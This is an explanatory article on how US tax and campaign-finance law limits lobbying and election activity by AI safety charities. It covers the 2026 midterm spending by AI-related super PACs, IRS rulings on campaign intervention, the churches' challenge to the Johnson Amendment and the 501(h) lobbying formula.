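# Tax-law limits on electoral activity by AI safety nonprofits

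## Why does a group's tax status decide what it may do in an election?

In the United States, the section of the tax code that exempts a nonprofit organisation from income tax also limits its political activity. A charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, may not support or oppose any candidate. A group that gives up deductible gifts may do some election work. A committee that exists to influence elections may spend all its money on them, but it must publish the names of its donors. AI safety organisations, which work to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, had little reason to care about these differences until the midterm elections of November 2026, when supporters of AI regulation and their opponents in the industry each spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress.

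### Charities, social welfare groups and super PACs

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for members of Congress, lists about thirty kinds of tax-exempt organisation. Most AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3). Such a charity must serve a charitable, scientific, educational or similar purpose. It may lobby only if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, and it may not take part in a political campaign at all. A charity funded by many sources usually counts as a public charity, while one funded by a single donor or a few is a private foundation and faces stricter rules.

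The statute requires a 501(c)(4) social welfare group to operate "exclusively for the promotion of social welfare". Under Treasury regulations, "exclusively" means "primarily", which leaves room for election work. The group may lobby without limit, even as its only activity, so long as the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. The purposes of charities and social welfare groups overlap a good deal, so the founders of a new organisation can often choose between the two. Chung says the choice depends on whether they need deductible gifts or political freedom more.

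A super PAC is a political committee that makes only independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines an independent expenditure as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with the candidate or a party. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts for this purpose, but it may not give money to candidates or parties. For tax purposes, it is a political organisation under section 527.

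| | Are gifts deductible? | May it lobby? | May it support candidates? | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | Within limits | No | To the IRS, but not to the public (private foundations: to both) |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | No | Yes, without limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Yes, if this is not its primary activity | Generally no |
| Super PAC (section 527) | No | Within limits | Yes, without limit, if independent of candidates and parties | Yes, publicly |

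The answers on gifts, lobbying and candidates follow a comparison chart from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which administers tax exemption. Charities report the names of their large donors to the IRS, which removes the names from the copies it releases unless the charity is a private foundation. Since 2020, social welfare groups have reported only the size of each large gift, though they keep the donors' names on file in case the IRS asks. A donor can therefore pay for election work through a social welfare group without being publicly named. Critics call such spending "dark money". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applies the label to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

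### Tax law and election law apply at the same time

Nonprofits must also follow campaign-finance law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* treats that law's restrictions on charities as additional to those in the tax code. An activity that one body of law allows may still break the other. Election law now allows a corporation, including an incorporated charity, to buy an advert urging people to vote for a senator, but a charity that did so would put its tax exemption at risk. Conversely, a social welfare group may not give money to a candidate for Congress, even if tax law would allow it, because election law forbids corporations to contribute to federal candidates.

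The two laws also cover different activity. The FEC counts spending as an independent expenditure only if it expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate. The IRS has no such requirement for campaign intervention, which is any activity that supports or opposes a candidate for public office. A leaflet that praises one candidate's record a week before polling day, without mentioning voting, may fall outside the FEC's definition and still lead the IRS to revoke a charity's tax-exempt status.

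The IRS's *Political and lobbying activities* calls campaign intervention and lobbying "two different things", with separate rules and separate consequences for breaking them, though people often confuse the two. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators directly or by urging the public to contact them, which is called grassroots lobbying. For example, the New York state legislator Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of large AI models, and then ran for Congress in 2026. A charity that pressed the legislature to pass the bill was lobbying, which it may do within limits. If the same charity had paid for a leaflet backing Bores in the primary, it would have intervened in a campaign, even if the leaflet praised him only for the bill.

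Legislation includes ballot measures, so a charity that campaigned on one of the 41 local measures about data centres in November 2026 was lobbying, even though the vote took place on election day. Senate confirmations of judges and officials also appear to count as legislation, since voters don't elect them. Research that sets out the evidence without taking sides between candidates generally counts as neither lobbying nor campaigning, and the same goes for conversations with government agencies about matters other than legislation. Much of an AI safety charity's ordinary work is of this kind.

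### The reasoning: Congress need not pay for political speech

Congress can make a group's tax treatment depend on whether it limits its speech about laws and candidates, even though such speech is close to the core of what the First Amendment protects. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Taxation With Representation (TWR) was a nonprofit that promoted its own view of the public interest in tax policy. The IRS refused it charity status because lobbying would make up a substantial part of its work. TWR sued, arguing that the refusal burdened its freedom of speech and that the law treated it unequally, since veterans' organisations could lobby heavily and still receive tax-deductible gifts.

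An appeals court rejected TWR's free-speech argument but accepted its argument about veterans. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both. It held that Congress had not restricted TWR's lobbying but had "simply chosen not to subsidize" it, and that declining to subsidize the exercise of a right does not infringe it. Congress therefore needed only a rational basis for treating veterans' groups differently, and the justices thought it could reasonably reward past military service with a subsidy it withheld from everyone else.

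Suppose a donor whose marginal tax rate is 30 per cent wants to give away $100,000 of her pre-tax income. If she gives to a charity, she deducts the gift and the charity receives the full $100,000. If she gives to a social welfare group, she first pays $30,000 in tax and the group receives $70,000. The deduction is in effect a $30,000 government subsidy to the charity. If the charity could then spend the gift on lobbying or a Senate race, other taxpayers, including those who wanted the other side to win, would be covering 30 per cent of the cost.

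This reasoning is weaker for a group that lobbies with only part of its money and does research or teaching with the rest. If the lobbying makes every gift to the group non-deductible, the law starts to look like a penalty on speech. The Court answered that TWR could split into a charity, which would receive deductible gifts for the research, and a social welfare group, which would lobby with money that nobody had deducted. TWR's founders had in fact set it up to take over the work of two such groups. Justice Blackmun, in a concurring opinion that Justices Brennan and Marshall joined, went further and reasoned that the lobbying limit was constitutional only because this option existed.

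*Regan* dealt with lobbying, and the Court did not rule on the ban on campaign intervention. But the same argument applies fairly easily to that ban, because a social welfare group can also do election work. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention* similarly describes the ban as a condition that Congress attached to the "privilege" of exemption.

### From 1934 to 2010

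The Court supplied this rationale long after Congress had written the rules, and there is little sign that legislators had worked it out themselves. In 1919 the Treasury held that groups spreading "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so gifts to them were not deductible. Courts disagreed about what that meant. Congress responded with the Revenue Act of 1934, which set the "no substantial part" limit on lobbying. Chung finds very little discussion of the limit in the record. One senator objected to deductions for gifts with "selfish" motives, but worried that the wording would catch unselfish groups too. Others replied that nobody could reliably tell the two apart. An early version of the bill also covered "participation in partisan politics", but House and Senate negotiators dropped that clause because they feared it was too broad.

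The campaign ban began as an amendment that Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate minority leader, offered from the floor in 1954. The Senate accepted it without debate. Johnson said he was extending an existing rule that denied exemption to groups that influence legislation, but the existing rule let charities lobby as long as they did not do too much of it. *Election Year Issues*, a training text for IRS staff by Kindell and Reilly, describes this mismatch as unresolved. To this day, a charity may do a modest amount of lobbying but no campaigning. In 1976 Congress relaxed the lobbying rule by letting most public charities choose, under section 501(h), to have their lobbying measured against a fixed spending formula. In 1987 it tightened the campaign ban by specifying that the ban covers opposing a candidate as well as supporting one. It also provided that a charity that loses its status for campaigning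 can never become a social welfare group.

The other half of the present system comes from election law and dates from 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on independent expenditures. Most nonprofits are corporations, and the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* credits the decision with opening a clearer path into campaigns for social welfare groups. Two months later, on 26 March, a federal appeals court decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for adverts about candidates, but contribution limits prevented them from doing so as they wished. The court struck down those limits for groups that spend only independently. The Institute for Free Speech's *What You Need To Know About SpeechNow* (2017) points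 out that this ruling produced super PACs, although people usually trace them to *Citizens United*. But the court upheld the duty to register and file regular reports, because voters have an interest in knowing who pays for political advertising, so super PACs have to name their donors.

Neither ruling changed the tax code, so the Johnson Amendment still barred charities from supporting or opposing candidates, while other groups could now spend unlimited amounts on elections.

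### AI safety money enters elections

For years, tax-law limits on electoral activity mattered little to people working on AI safety. Most of their organisations were charities that did research and policy advice and lived on grants, many of them from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Then, in August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network, with about $100 million to push for light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model for such groups, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who did not. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), donors on the safety side said they gave mainly because they feared a repeat that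 would leave candidates afraid to say anything about AI.

A rival network, Public First, followed within months. Its backers included Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The two sides opposed each other in June 2026, when Bores sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent a little over $8.1 million to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

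Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the cycle's races by mid-October 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a lower figure for a later date because it counts only independent expenditures by super PACs, leaving out the individual gifts that Curi includes. It puts this spending, as of 6 November, at $44.4 million on the pro-regulation side, about 61 per cent of the total, and $27.9 million on the industry side. The pro-regulation figure includes groups that Gage classes as "AI populists", which object more to the companies' power than to the technology's dangers. The final total may well be higher, because the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

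None of this money could lawfully come from a charity, which ruled out most of the organisations that had built the field. Some of it came from AI researchers giving in their own names. For the rest, supporters needed other types of organisation. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes Public First Action as a social welfare group with ties to three PACs. Tech workers back Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million by October across a super PAC and a 501(c)(4).

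## What may an AI safety charity say and do during a campaign?

A charity can argue about AI policy right up to polling day, but it can't support or oppose a candidate, and a statement about policy can also do that. Section 501(c)(3) denies tax exemption to any group that intervenes in "any political campaign on behalf of (or in opposition to) any candidate". Intervening includes publishing or distributing statements. Unlike the limit on lobbying, the ban has no exception for small amounts, so one sentence in a newsletter can break it.

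The Treasury's regulation adds that intervention may be direct or indirect. It defines a candidate as someone who "offers himself, or is proposed by others" for elective office, whether national, state or local. An AI charity could therefore count as intervening before anyone has declared, for example by joining public calls for a friendly state legislator to run for Congress. The regulation's only examples of intervention are written and spoken statements for or against a candidate. In less obvious cases, the IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances.

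### Twenty-one situations

The best guide to how it does so is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), which applies the ban to 21 invented situations. A revenue ruling sets out the agency's reading of the law on given facts. Charities may rely on it if their own facts match, though courts need not follow it. The IRS found intervention in nine of the situations and none in the other twelve. Several make natural pairs:

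| Activity | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out the vote | A registration booth that mentions no candidate or party | A phone bank that offers lifts to the polls only to voters who agree with the challenger |
| A leader's endorsement | A hospital's chief executive appears, with job title, in an advert that the candidate's committee paid for | A university president endorses a candidate in the alumni newsletter |
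| Candidates as speakers | A society invites every candidate for a seat to speak on equal terms | A church invites one Senate candidate to preach, and he asks for votes |
| Renting out property | A museum rents its hall to a campaign at the standard fee, first come, first served | A theatre rents its mailing list to one campaign and refuses the others |
| Websites | A neutral voter guide links to every candidate's site | A church's site asks readers to support a parishioner for town council |

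A disclaimer and reimbursement may not stop a leader's endorsement from counting as intervention by the charity. In one IRS example, a university president endorsed a candidate in the university's newsletter, called the endorsement his "personal opinion" and paid for his column's share of the printing. The IRS still found intervention because the newsletter was an official publication. In another, a hospital executive's endorsement was acceptable even though the advert named the hospital, because the hospital had neither paid for nor published it. Each example involves only one kind of activity, and the IRS warns that combining several might change the answer.

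Web links have their own difficulty, because the linked page can change. The IRS holds a charity responsible for keeping up a link even if somebody else controls the page, and advises it to check what is there. It looks at the context of the link, whether it serves a charitable purpose, whether all candidates are represented, and how directly it leads to the political material. One hospital linked to a newspaper article about its treatments. The newspaper had endorsed candidates elsewhere on its site, but the IRS did not object. A link from an AI charity straight to another group's endorsement page would be much harder to defend. (Sharing a website with a politically active sister group raises further problems, mostly about who pays for what.)

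### When does talking about an issue become campaigning?

Charities may take positions on public questions, including ones that divide the candidates. The IRS lists seven factors for deciding whether a statement counts as campaign intervention. A statement is more likely to count if it identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of a candidate's positions or actions, comes close to an election, mentions voting or an election, or takes up an issue that distinguishes the candidates. It is less likely to count if it belongs to a continuing series timed independently of elections, or if its timing follows some other event, such as a scheduled legislative vote.

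The IRS does not weight the factors, so its worked examples matter more than the list. In one, a university buys newspaper adverts shortly before a primary. The adverts criticise a senator on the ballot for having opposed student aid, and ask readers to tell him to vote for a pending bill. In another, an education charity runs radio adverts shortly before an election in which the governor is seeking another term. The adverts describe underfunded schools without mentioning the governor's position, and end by asking listeners to tell the governor what they think.

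The IRS allowed the advert that mentioned the senator but not the adverts that mentioned the governor, although only the first criticised anyone. In the senator's case, the Senate was about to vote on the bill, and education had not become an issue in the race. In the governor's case, no vote on school funding was due, the governor's opponent had made school funding a campaign issue, and the adverts were not part of a series.

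A charity can intervene in a campaign without naming a candidate or party. In an IRS example, the director of a community development charity speaks at its annual dinner the month before a state senate election in which one candidate supports mass transit and the other supports roads. He argues for transit and tells the guests to use their power when they vote for state senator. He mentions no candidate or party, but the IRS treats the speech as intervention. An AI charity would have run the same risk if its head had told a Manhattan audience in June 2026 that the coming primary was their chance to get AI under control.

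### Scorecards, questionnaires and other likely cases

Two older IRS rulings bear on whether an AI charity may publish a scorecard in October that grades members of Congress on their votes on AI bills. The IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* still lists both. In Revenue Ruling 78-248, a conservation group compiled incumbents' votes on land conservation into a guide and distributed it widely during a campaign. The guide was factual and endorsed nobody, but the IRS took its focus on one subject as a sign that the group was not simply educating voters. In Revenue Ruling 80-282, the IRS let a group mark members' votes as agreeing or disagreeing with the group's own positions. That group covered every member, did not identify who was up for re-election, and sent the results to its usual few thousand newsletter readers after the congressional session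 ended.

The October scorecard is much more like the conservation guide, so it would very likely count as intervention. The charity could reduce the risk by covering every member of the legislature, publishing after the legislative session ends and sending the scorecard only to its regular readers.

A questionnaire sent to every candidate in a race is somewhat safer, since challengers can answer too. The IRS looks for bias in both the questions and the published guide. In the 1978 ruling, it approved a questionnaire that covered a wide variety of issues chosen for their interest to voters generally. A questionnaire that asks only about AI has the same problem as the conservation group's guide, which is its focus on one issue. If it also asks candidates whether they would support the charity's preferred bill, it comes close to grading them against the charity's programme, which the IRS treats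 as a warning sign at candidate debates. An AI-only questionnaire with published answers would therefore tend to count as campaign intervention. The charity might do better to offer a few neutral AI questions to a civic group that runs a general voter guide.

Praise for a bill whose author is on the ballot is a harder case, and the RAISE Act shows how the answer can change during a campaign. Alex Bores, the bill's author, announced his run for Congress on 20 October 2025, the governor signed the Act that December, and the primary was on 23 June 2026. If a charity had urged the governor in November to sign "Alex Bores's bill", it would have identified and praised a candidate. But the primary was seven months away and the governor still had to decide, so that praise leans towards being permitted. By June there was no decision left to influence, so the same praise, aimed at voters in his district,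 leans clearly towards campaign intervention. Replacing his name with "the RAISE Act's author" would not help much, because the IRS also counts pictures and distinctive parts of a candidate's biography as identification.

Part of this change was outside any charity's control. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, declared Bores its main target in November 2025. According to Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Bores then talked about AI often and arguably made it his leading issue. The industry's adverts thus helped make AI an issue that distinguished the candidates, which is one factor that counts against a charity speaking about it. A charity that had published regular briefings on the Act all year could have continued them in June, but would have been wise not to mention Bores.

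Giving a standard AI policy briefing to every campaign that asks is more likely to be permitted than not, although none of the 21 situations covers it. The IRS's questions about renting property carry over fairly well: whether the service is open to all candidates in the race on equal terms, whether the public can get it too, and whether the charity provides it anyway. A standard briefing meets all three conditions. If only one campaign asks, the charity would be safer offering the same briefing to the others. Drafting a candidate's debate answers or collecting material against an opponent would be intervention, even if every campaign had access to the service.

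An AI charity may invite a legislator who is running for office to speak at its conference as the author of a law, provided that it chose the speaker solely for reasons other than the candidacy and nobody at the event campaigns or mentions the race. If it invites the legislator as a candidate, it must give the rivals an equal opportunity to speak. In the IRS's example, a charity that invites one candidate to speak at its well-attended annual banquet and the other at a sparsely attended meeting has probably broken the ban.

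### Staff speaking for themselves

The ban applies to the organisation, so its director may endorse a candidate as a private citizen. In one IRS example, a well-known minister calls for a candidate's re-election at the candidate's headquarters, and the local newspaper identifies him as the minister of his church. The IRS finds no intervention, because he used none of the church's assets, publications or functions and did not claim to speak for it. In another example, the chairman of a conservation charity urges members at one of its regular meetings to vote for a candidate, and the IRS does find intervention.

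A director's endorsement on a personal social media account is similar to the minister's endorsement and is more likely to be permitted than not. It becomes riskier if the director normally uses that account to announce the charity's work. The charity's own account should not repost the endorsement.

*Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers* (2024), by staff of the Effective Ventures charities, passes on precautions that law firms recommend. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff.) Employees should keep political messages out of work email, newsletters and any Slack workspace where they represent the charity. They should not use contact lists they have through their jobs, or make campaign announcements at the charity's events. The guide also warns that calling oneself a private citizen may not be enough when someone has an audience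 because of their role, as when a group organiser shares a political announcement at a group meeting.

### Users' posts on a charity's forum

Charities run two websites that host much of the discussion about AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, describes itself as a registered 501(c)(3). The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, was part of Effective Ventures in 2024. Users of both sites discuss elections and sometimes ask one another for money.

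On the day Bores announced his campaign, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) urged LessWrong readers to give Bores up to $7,000, the legal maximum for the primary and general elections combined. Neyman estimated that each additional $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. The April 2026 follow-up asked for $3,500 and for volunteers. Neyman wrote "in my personal capacity". If Lightcone had published either appeal in its own name, it would have intervened in the campaign.

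It is unsettled whether a charity is responsible for what its users write. In Announcement 2000-84, the IRS asked for public comment on this question and on whether it matters if the charity moderates or edits the discussion. The 2007 ruling covers what a charity posts and links to, but not what its users post. The nearest analogies are the museum that rents its hall to anyone at the usual fee and, from an older ruling, a charity's broadcasting station that gave all candidates reasonable amounts of air time. A forum that anyone may use on the same terms looks similar to these, so hosting Neyman's posts is more likely permitted than not.

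That could change if the staff featured or emailed an appeal for one candidate, or removed posts supporting that candidate's rivals. One commenter noticed that Neyman's donation link contained a code for LessWrong, which let the campaign see where its donors had come from. The code alone does not make the appeal Lightcone's, but it would be evidence against Lightcone if its staff had asked for it.

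Neither the EA Forum nor LessWrong forbids users to urge votes or donations, but both limit where political posts appear. The EA Forum puts posts for or against a candidate in its "Personal Blog" category, which keeps them off the front page unless a reader changes the default settings. They still appear in the list of all posts and on the writer's profile. LessWrong's moderators keep current American politics off the front page unless the writer tries hard to be timeless and non-partisan, but they allow it elsewhere on the site.

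The moderators' stated reasons are polarisation and the quality of discussion rather than tax law. A user whose election post lost its front-page place in November 2024 objected in *Politics and the EA Forum* that effective altruists, if anybody, should be able to discuss such matters rationally. But the rules also help legally, because the charity hosts political appeals without promoting them, provided the moderators treat supporters of every candidate alike.

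On the EA Forum, the 2024 *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers* tells people who might seem to speak for an organisation to state explicitly that their political advocacy on the Forum is a personal comment. Neyman went further and replaced the EA Forum copy of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* with a link to the original, so that newcomers would not mistake the post for the view of the whole community.

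### What happens to a charity that breaks the ban?

The IRS can revoke the charity's exemption. Income tax may not matter much to a grant-funded AI research group, since it has little profit to tax. Losing deductible gifts and foundation grants would hurt it more. The 1987 law would also bar it from continuing as a social welfare group.

Congress also created a separate set of taxes that year, in section 4955 of the tax code. The IRS may impose them as well as revoking exemption or instead of it. Suppose a charity spends $40,000 on an advert for a candidate:

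- The charity owes 10 per cent, or $4,000.
- A manager who agreed to the advert, knowing it to be a political expenditure, owes 2.5 per cent, or $1,000. The limit is $5,000 per expenditure, and a manager who had reasonable cause and did not act wilfully owes nothing.
- If the charity does not correct the breach in time, it owes a further 100 per cent, or $40,000. Correcting it means recovering as much of the money as possible and setting up safeguards against a repeat.
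- A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50 per cent. That would be $20,000 here, but the law caps it at $10,000.

These taxes depend on the amount spent. A social media post from the charity's account that breaks the ban might cost only a few dollars of staff time and lead to almost no tax, but it still puts the exemption at risk.

The IRS rarely revokes a charity's tax exemption for electoral activity. In an election-year letter, the IRS (2008) wrote that it usually warned the charities it found in breach, and had proposed revocation "only in a few egregious cases". The best-known case reached a federal appeals court as *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000). Four days before the 1992 presidential election, the Church at Pierce Creek in New York State placed full-page adverts in *USA Today* and the *Washington Times*, urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton and inviting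 tax-deductible donations to cover the cost. In 1995 the IRS revoked the church's exemption, the first time a genuine church had lost its exemption for political activity.

The church argued that the revocation violated its religious freedom and that the IRS had singled it out, since other churches had hosted candidates and kept their status. The court rejected both arguments. On religious freedom, it held that losing a tax benefit left the church with less money but did not stop it from practising its religion, and that the church could set up a social welfare group to speak about candidates. The claim of being singled out failed because none of the other churches had bought newspaper adverts against a candidate and asked for deductible gifts to pay for them.

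The punishment was mild for the church, which could claim its tax exemption again as soon as it stopped campaigning, because churches do not need to apply to the IRS for exemption. A secular AI charity would have to reapply, and would probably lose many of its funders in the meantime.

### The churches' challenge to the ban

Religious groups are challenging the ban in court, and the government has largely sided with them. In August 2024, National Religious Broadcasters, Intercessors for America and two Texas churches sued the IRS. The National Catholic Register's *Churches Still Barred From Making Political Endorsements as Federal Judge Dismisses Case* reports that they said the ban violated free speech and religious freedom and was too vague to be constitutional.

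In July 2025 the IRS stopped opposing the plaintiffs and joined them in proposing a consent judgment, a settlement that a court turns into an order. The parties agreed that a house of worship does not intervene in a campaign when it speaks in good faith to its congregation about electoral politics from the viewpoint of its faith, through its usual channels and in connection with religious services. Americans United, which campaigns for the separation of church and state, tried to join the case because the IRS would no longer defend the law, according to its *National Religious Broadcasters, et al. v. Long*.

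*Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case* (Leddy, 2026) reports that Judge J. Campbell Barker refused to approve the settlement and dismissed the case on 31 March 2026. He did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. The Anti-Injunction Act stops people from suing to block a tax before the government has imposed it. The churches relied on constitutional rights, but the judge said they wanted relief from "threatened enforcement of a condition for tax benefits" (quoted in ECFA's *New IRS Guidance Anticipated on Johnson Amendment*). Their lawyer replied that nobody should have to risk punishment to defend a constitutional right.

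The plaintiffs appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked that court to reverse the dismissal. The department relies on an exception to the Anti-Injunction Act, according to *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (Da Silva, 2026), which the lead plaintiff published. The department also argues that enforcing the ban against this kind of speech would interfere in churches' internal affairs. Americans United and the Freedom From Religion Foundation filed briefs on the other side. The Fifth Circuit had not ruled by early December. A reversal would only allow the plaintiffs to continue their case.

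The Treasury is also working on guidance. Three days after the dismissal, it promised "clear, administrable standards for houses of worship", as quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Johnson Amendment Guidance* (2026). The Treasury and IRS had hoped to finish the project by 30 June 2026, according to EY (2025), which expected proposed regulations. They missed that date, and Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) shows the project again in the plan of 29 September, which runs until the end of September 2027. No guidance had appeared by early December.

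A secular AI charity would gain nothing from the settlement as the parties drafted it, because it has no congregation or religious services and the order would have bound the IRS only in its dealings with the plaintiff churches. The Justice Department's argument about church affairs has no secular counterpart either. The entry in the Treasury's plan refers to the ban in general, so broader guidance is possible, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* expected the guidance to follow the IRS's position in the churches' case.

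A secular charity might sue, arguing that the exception favours religion. In *Texas Monthly v. Bullock* (1989) the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax exemption that Texas gave only to religious publications. But a court that accepted this argument could cancel the churches' exception, which would leave AI safety charities no better off.

### Arguments for and against the ban

The main argument for the ban is that other taxpayers should not have to help pay for a donor's adverts for or against Bores, the same reasoning about subsidies that the Supreme Court applied to lobbying in *Regan*. Super PACs cannot offer donors the tax deduction or the anonymity that charities can, so without the ban much of the money that AI groups on both sides spent through super PACs in 2026 might have moved into charities.

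The ban also protects charities from pressure to take sides. The Wild Hunt's *Court Dismisses Effort to Loosen Restrictions on Church Political Speech and Endorsements* reports that Diana Yentel of the National Council of Nonprofits welcomed the Texas dismissal, saying it preserved public trust and kept partisan influence from distorting charities' missions. This protection is particularly relevant to AI safety groups because they need to work with whichever party is in power. The Effective Ventures staff worried in 2024 that if one party adopts an issue as its own, the next government may undo the work.

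Opponents reply that the government should not make a tax benefit depend on silence about candidates. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, argues in *The Pulpit Must Remain Free as the Founders Envisioned* that the IRS can take away a church's exemption as soon as a pastor applies religious teaching to the candidates in an election. Courts usually answer that the group can speak through a social welfare affiliate. That answer is not entirely convincing for a sermon, because an affiliate has no pulpit. It works better for an AI charity, whose analysis of a candidate's record would read the same under another organisation's name.

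The complaint about vagueness applies equally to secular charities. Guinane's *Wanted* argued for replacing the facts-and-circumstances test with a bright-line test. OMB Watch's *Overcaution and Confusion* (2007) describes a panel of nonprofit lawyers who also wanted the rules changed, because charities that cannot tell what is lawful tend to say too little. The RAISE Act example supports their view, since commenting on the law became riskier for a charity partly because a super PAC attacked the law's author.

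This is a good argument for a clearer rule, but not for abolishing the ban. A clear rule can also be too easy to get round. If the IRS banned only explicit calls to vote for or against a candidate, the test the FEC uses to define independent expenditures, a charity could spend deductible gifts in the week before the primary on adverts asking New Yorkers to thank Alex Bores. The Bright Lines Project, a group of nonprofit lawyers convened by the advocacy organisation Public Citizen, proposed a stricter rule. It would cover any statement that refers to an identifiable candidate and reflects a view of that candidate, with exceptions for cases such as lobbying on a pending bill. The adverts thanking Bores would then break the ban, while a June newsletter that explained the RAISE Act without mentioning him would not, whatever Leading the Future was broadcasting at the time.

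## How much lobbying may a charity do?

Most public charities can choose how the IRS measures their lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of their activities. If they make the 501(h) election, a formula sets a dollar limit instead. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election.

### How much is "substantial"?

Neither Congress nor the IRS has ever said what percentage of a charity's activity counts as "substantial" lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) traces the usual rule of thumb, 5 per cent of a group's "time and effort", to a federal court decision from the 1950s. Later courts did not turn it into a rule. In 1972 an appeals court refused to use a percentage and weighed the lobbying against the group's aims and circumstances. In 1974 another court found lobbying substantial where it took up roughly a sixth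 to a fifth of a group's spending. A charity that spends 10 per cent of its budget on lobbying therefore cannot be sure whether its lobbying is substantial. Political Law Briefing (2026), a white paper for organisations that lobby, warns of the same uncertainty.

Under the test, the IRS considers the time that staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money. A small AI safety group whose volunteers call Senate offices every evening could in principle fail the test while spending almost nothing.

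It is also unclear what counts as lobbying for a charity that has not made the election. Regulations define lobbying in detail, but those definitions do not apply to such charities, according to the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990).

This vagueness leads cautious directors to stay well below any plausible limit, or not to lobby at all, because the main penalty is severe. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption. It then owes a tax of 5 per cent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, may owe another 5 per cent. As with campaigning, the charity cannot operate as a social welfare group afterwards.

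### The 501(h) formula

Under the election, the ceiling depends only on the charity's exempt-purpose spending for the year. That is roughly its annual budget, including the lobbying but leaving out investment costs and some fundraising. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the ceiling as the sum of:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
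- 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million, until the total reaches $1 million.

The charity may spend at most a quarter of its ceiling on grassroots lobbying. Direct lobbying has no limit of its own, so it can take up the whole amount. The first $1.5 million of spending always yields $225,000 ($100,000 plus $75,000 plus $50,000), which makes the rest of the sum short:

| Annual spending | Calculation | Total ceiling | Grassroots ceiling |
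|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $225,000 + 5% of $1.5 million | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| $10 million | $225,000 + 5% of $8.5 million | $650,000 | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $225,000 + 5% of $15.5 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |

The lobbying limit stops rising once a charity's annual spending reaches $17 million. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity that also makes grants, had expenses of $379 million in 2022, an exceptional year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Its lobbying limit was still $1 million, about a quarter of one per cent of those expenses.

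For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year, making the election sets the lobbying ceiling at 5 per cent of the budget plus $150,000, which is more than the 5 per cent rule of thumb allows. The rule of thumb allows more only above $20 million, because the formula is capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $100 million a year might prefer the vague test, under which 5 per cent would be $5 million, though there is no guarantee that this much is safe. Critics of the formula object to the cap and the sliding scale for this reason. Congress has also never adjusted the cap for inflation, and $1 million in 1976 had the buying power of more than $5 million today.

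Smaller charities have little reason not to elect. They can file the one-page Form 5768 at any time during the tax year in which they want the formula to apply. A charity that lobbies against a bill in November can file in December and have the formula cover the whole year. The election continues until the charity revokes it, and a revocation takes effect only from the following year.

The formula also counts only money, so it excludes volunteers' unpaid time but includes the cost of recruiting and training them to lobby, along with the other costs of lobbying. RAISE Center's *When Does Your Activity Become Lobbying* (2026), a guide for charities, lists staff time and overheads among these costs, and counts research or preparation from the point when its main purpose becomes lobbying. If a policy analyst spends a month preparing to lobby on a bill and an hour in a senator's office, the charity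 counts the analyst's time for both.

### Going over the ceiling

A charity that exceeds its lobbying ceiling owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess. It can exceed the grassroots ceiling while staying under the total ceiling. Under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the charity pays the tax on whichever excess is larger.

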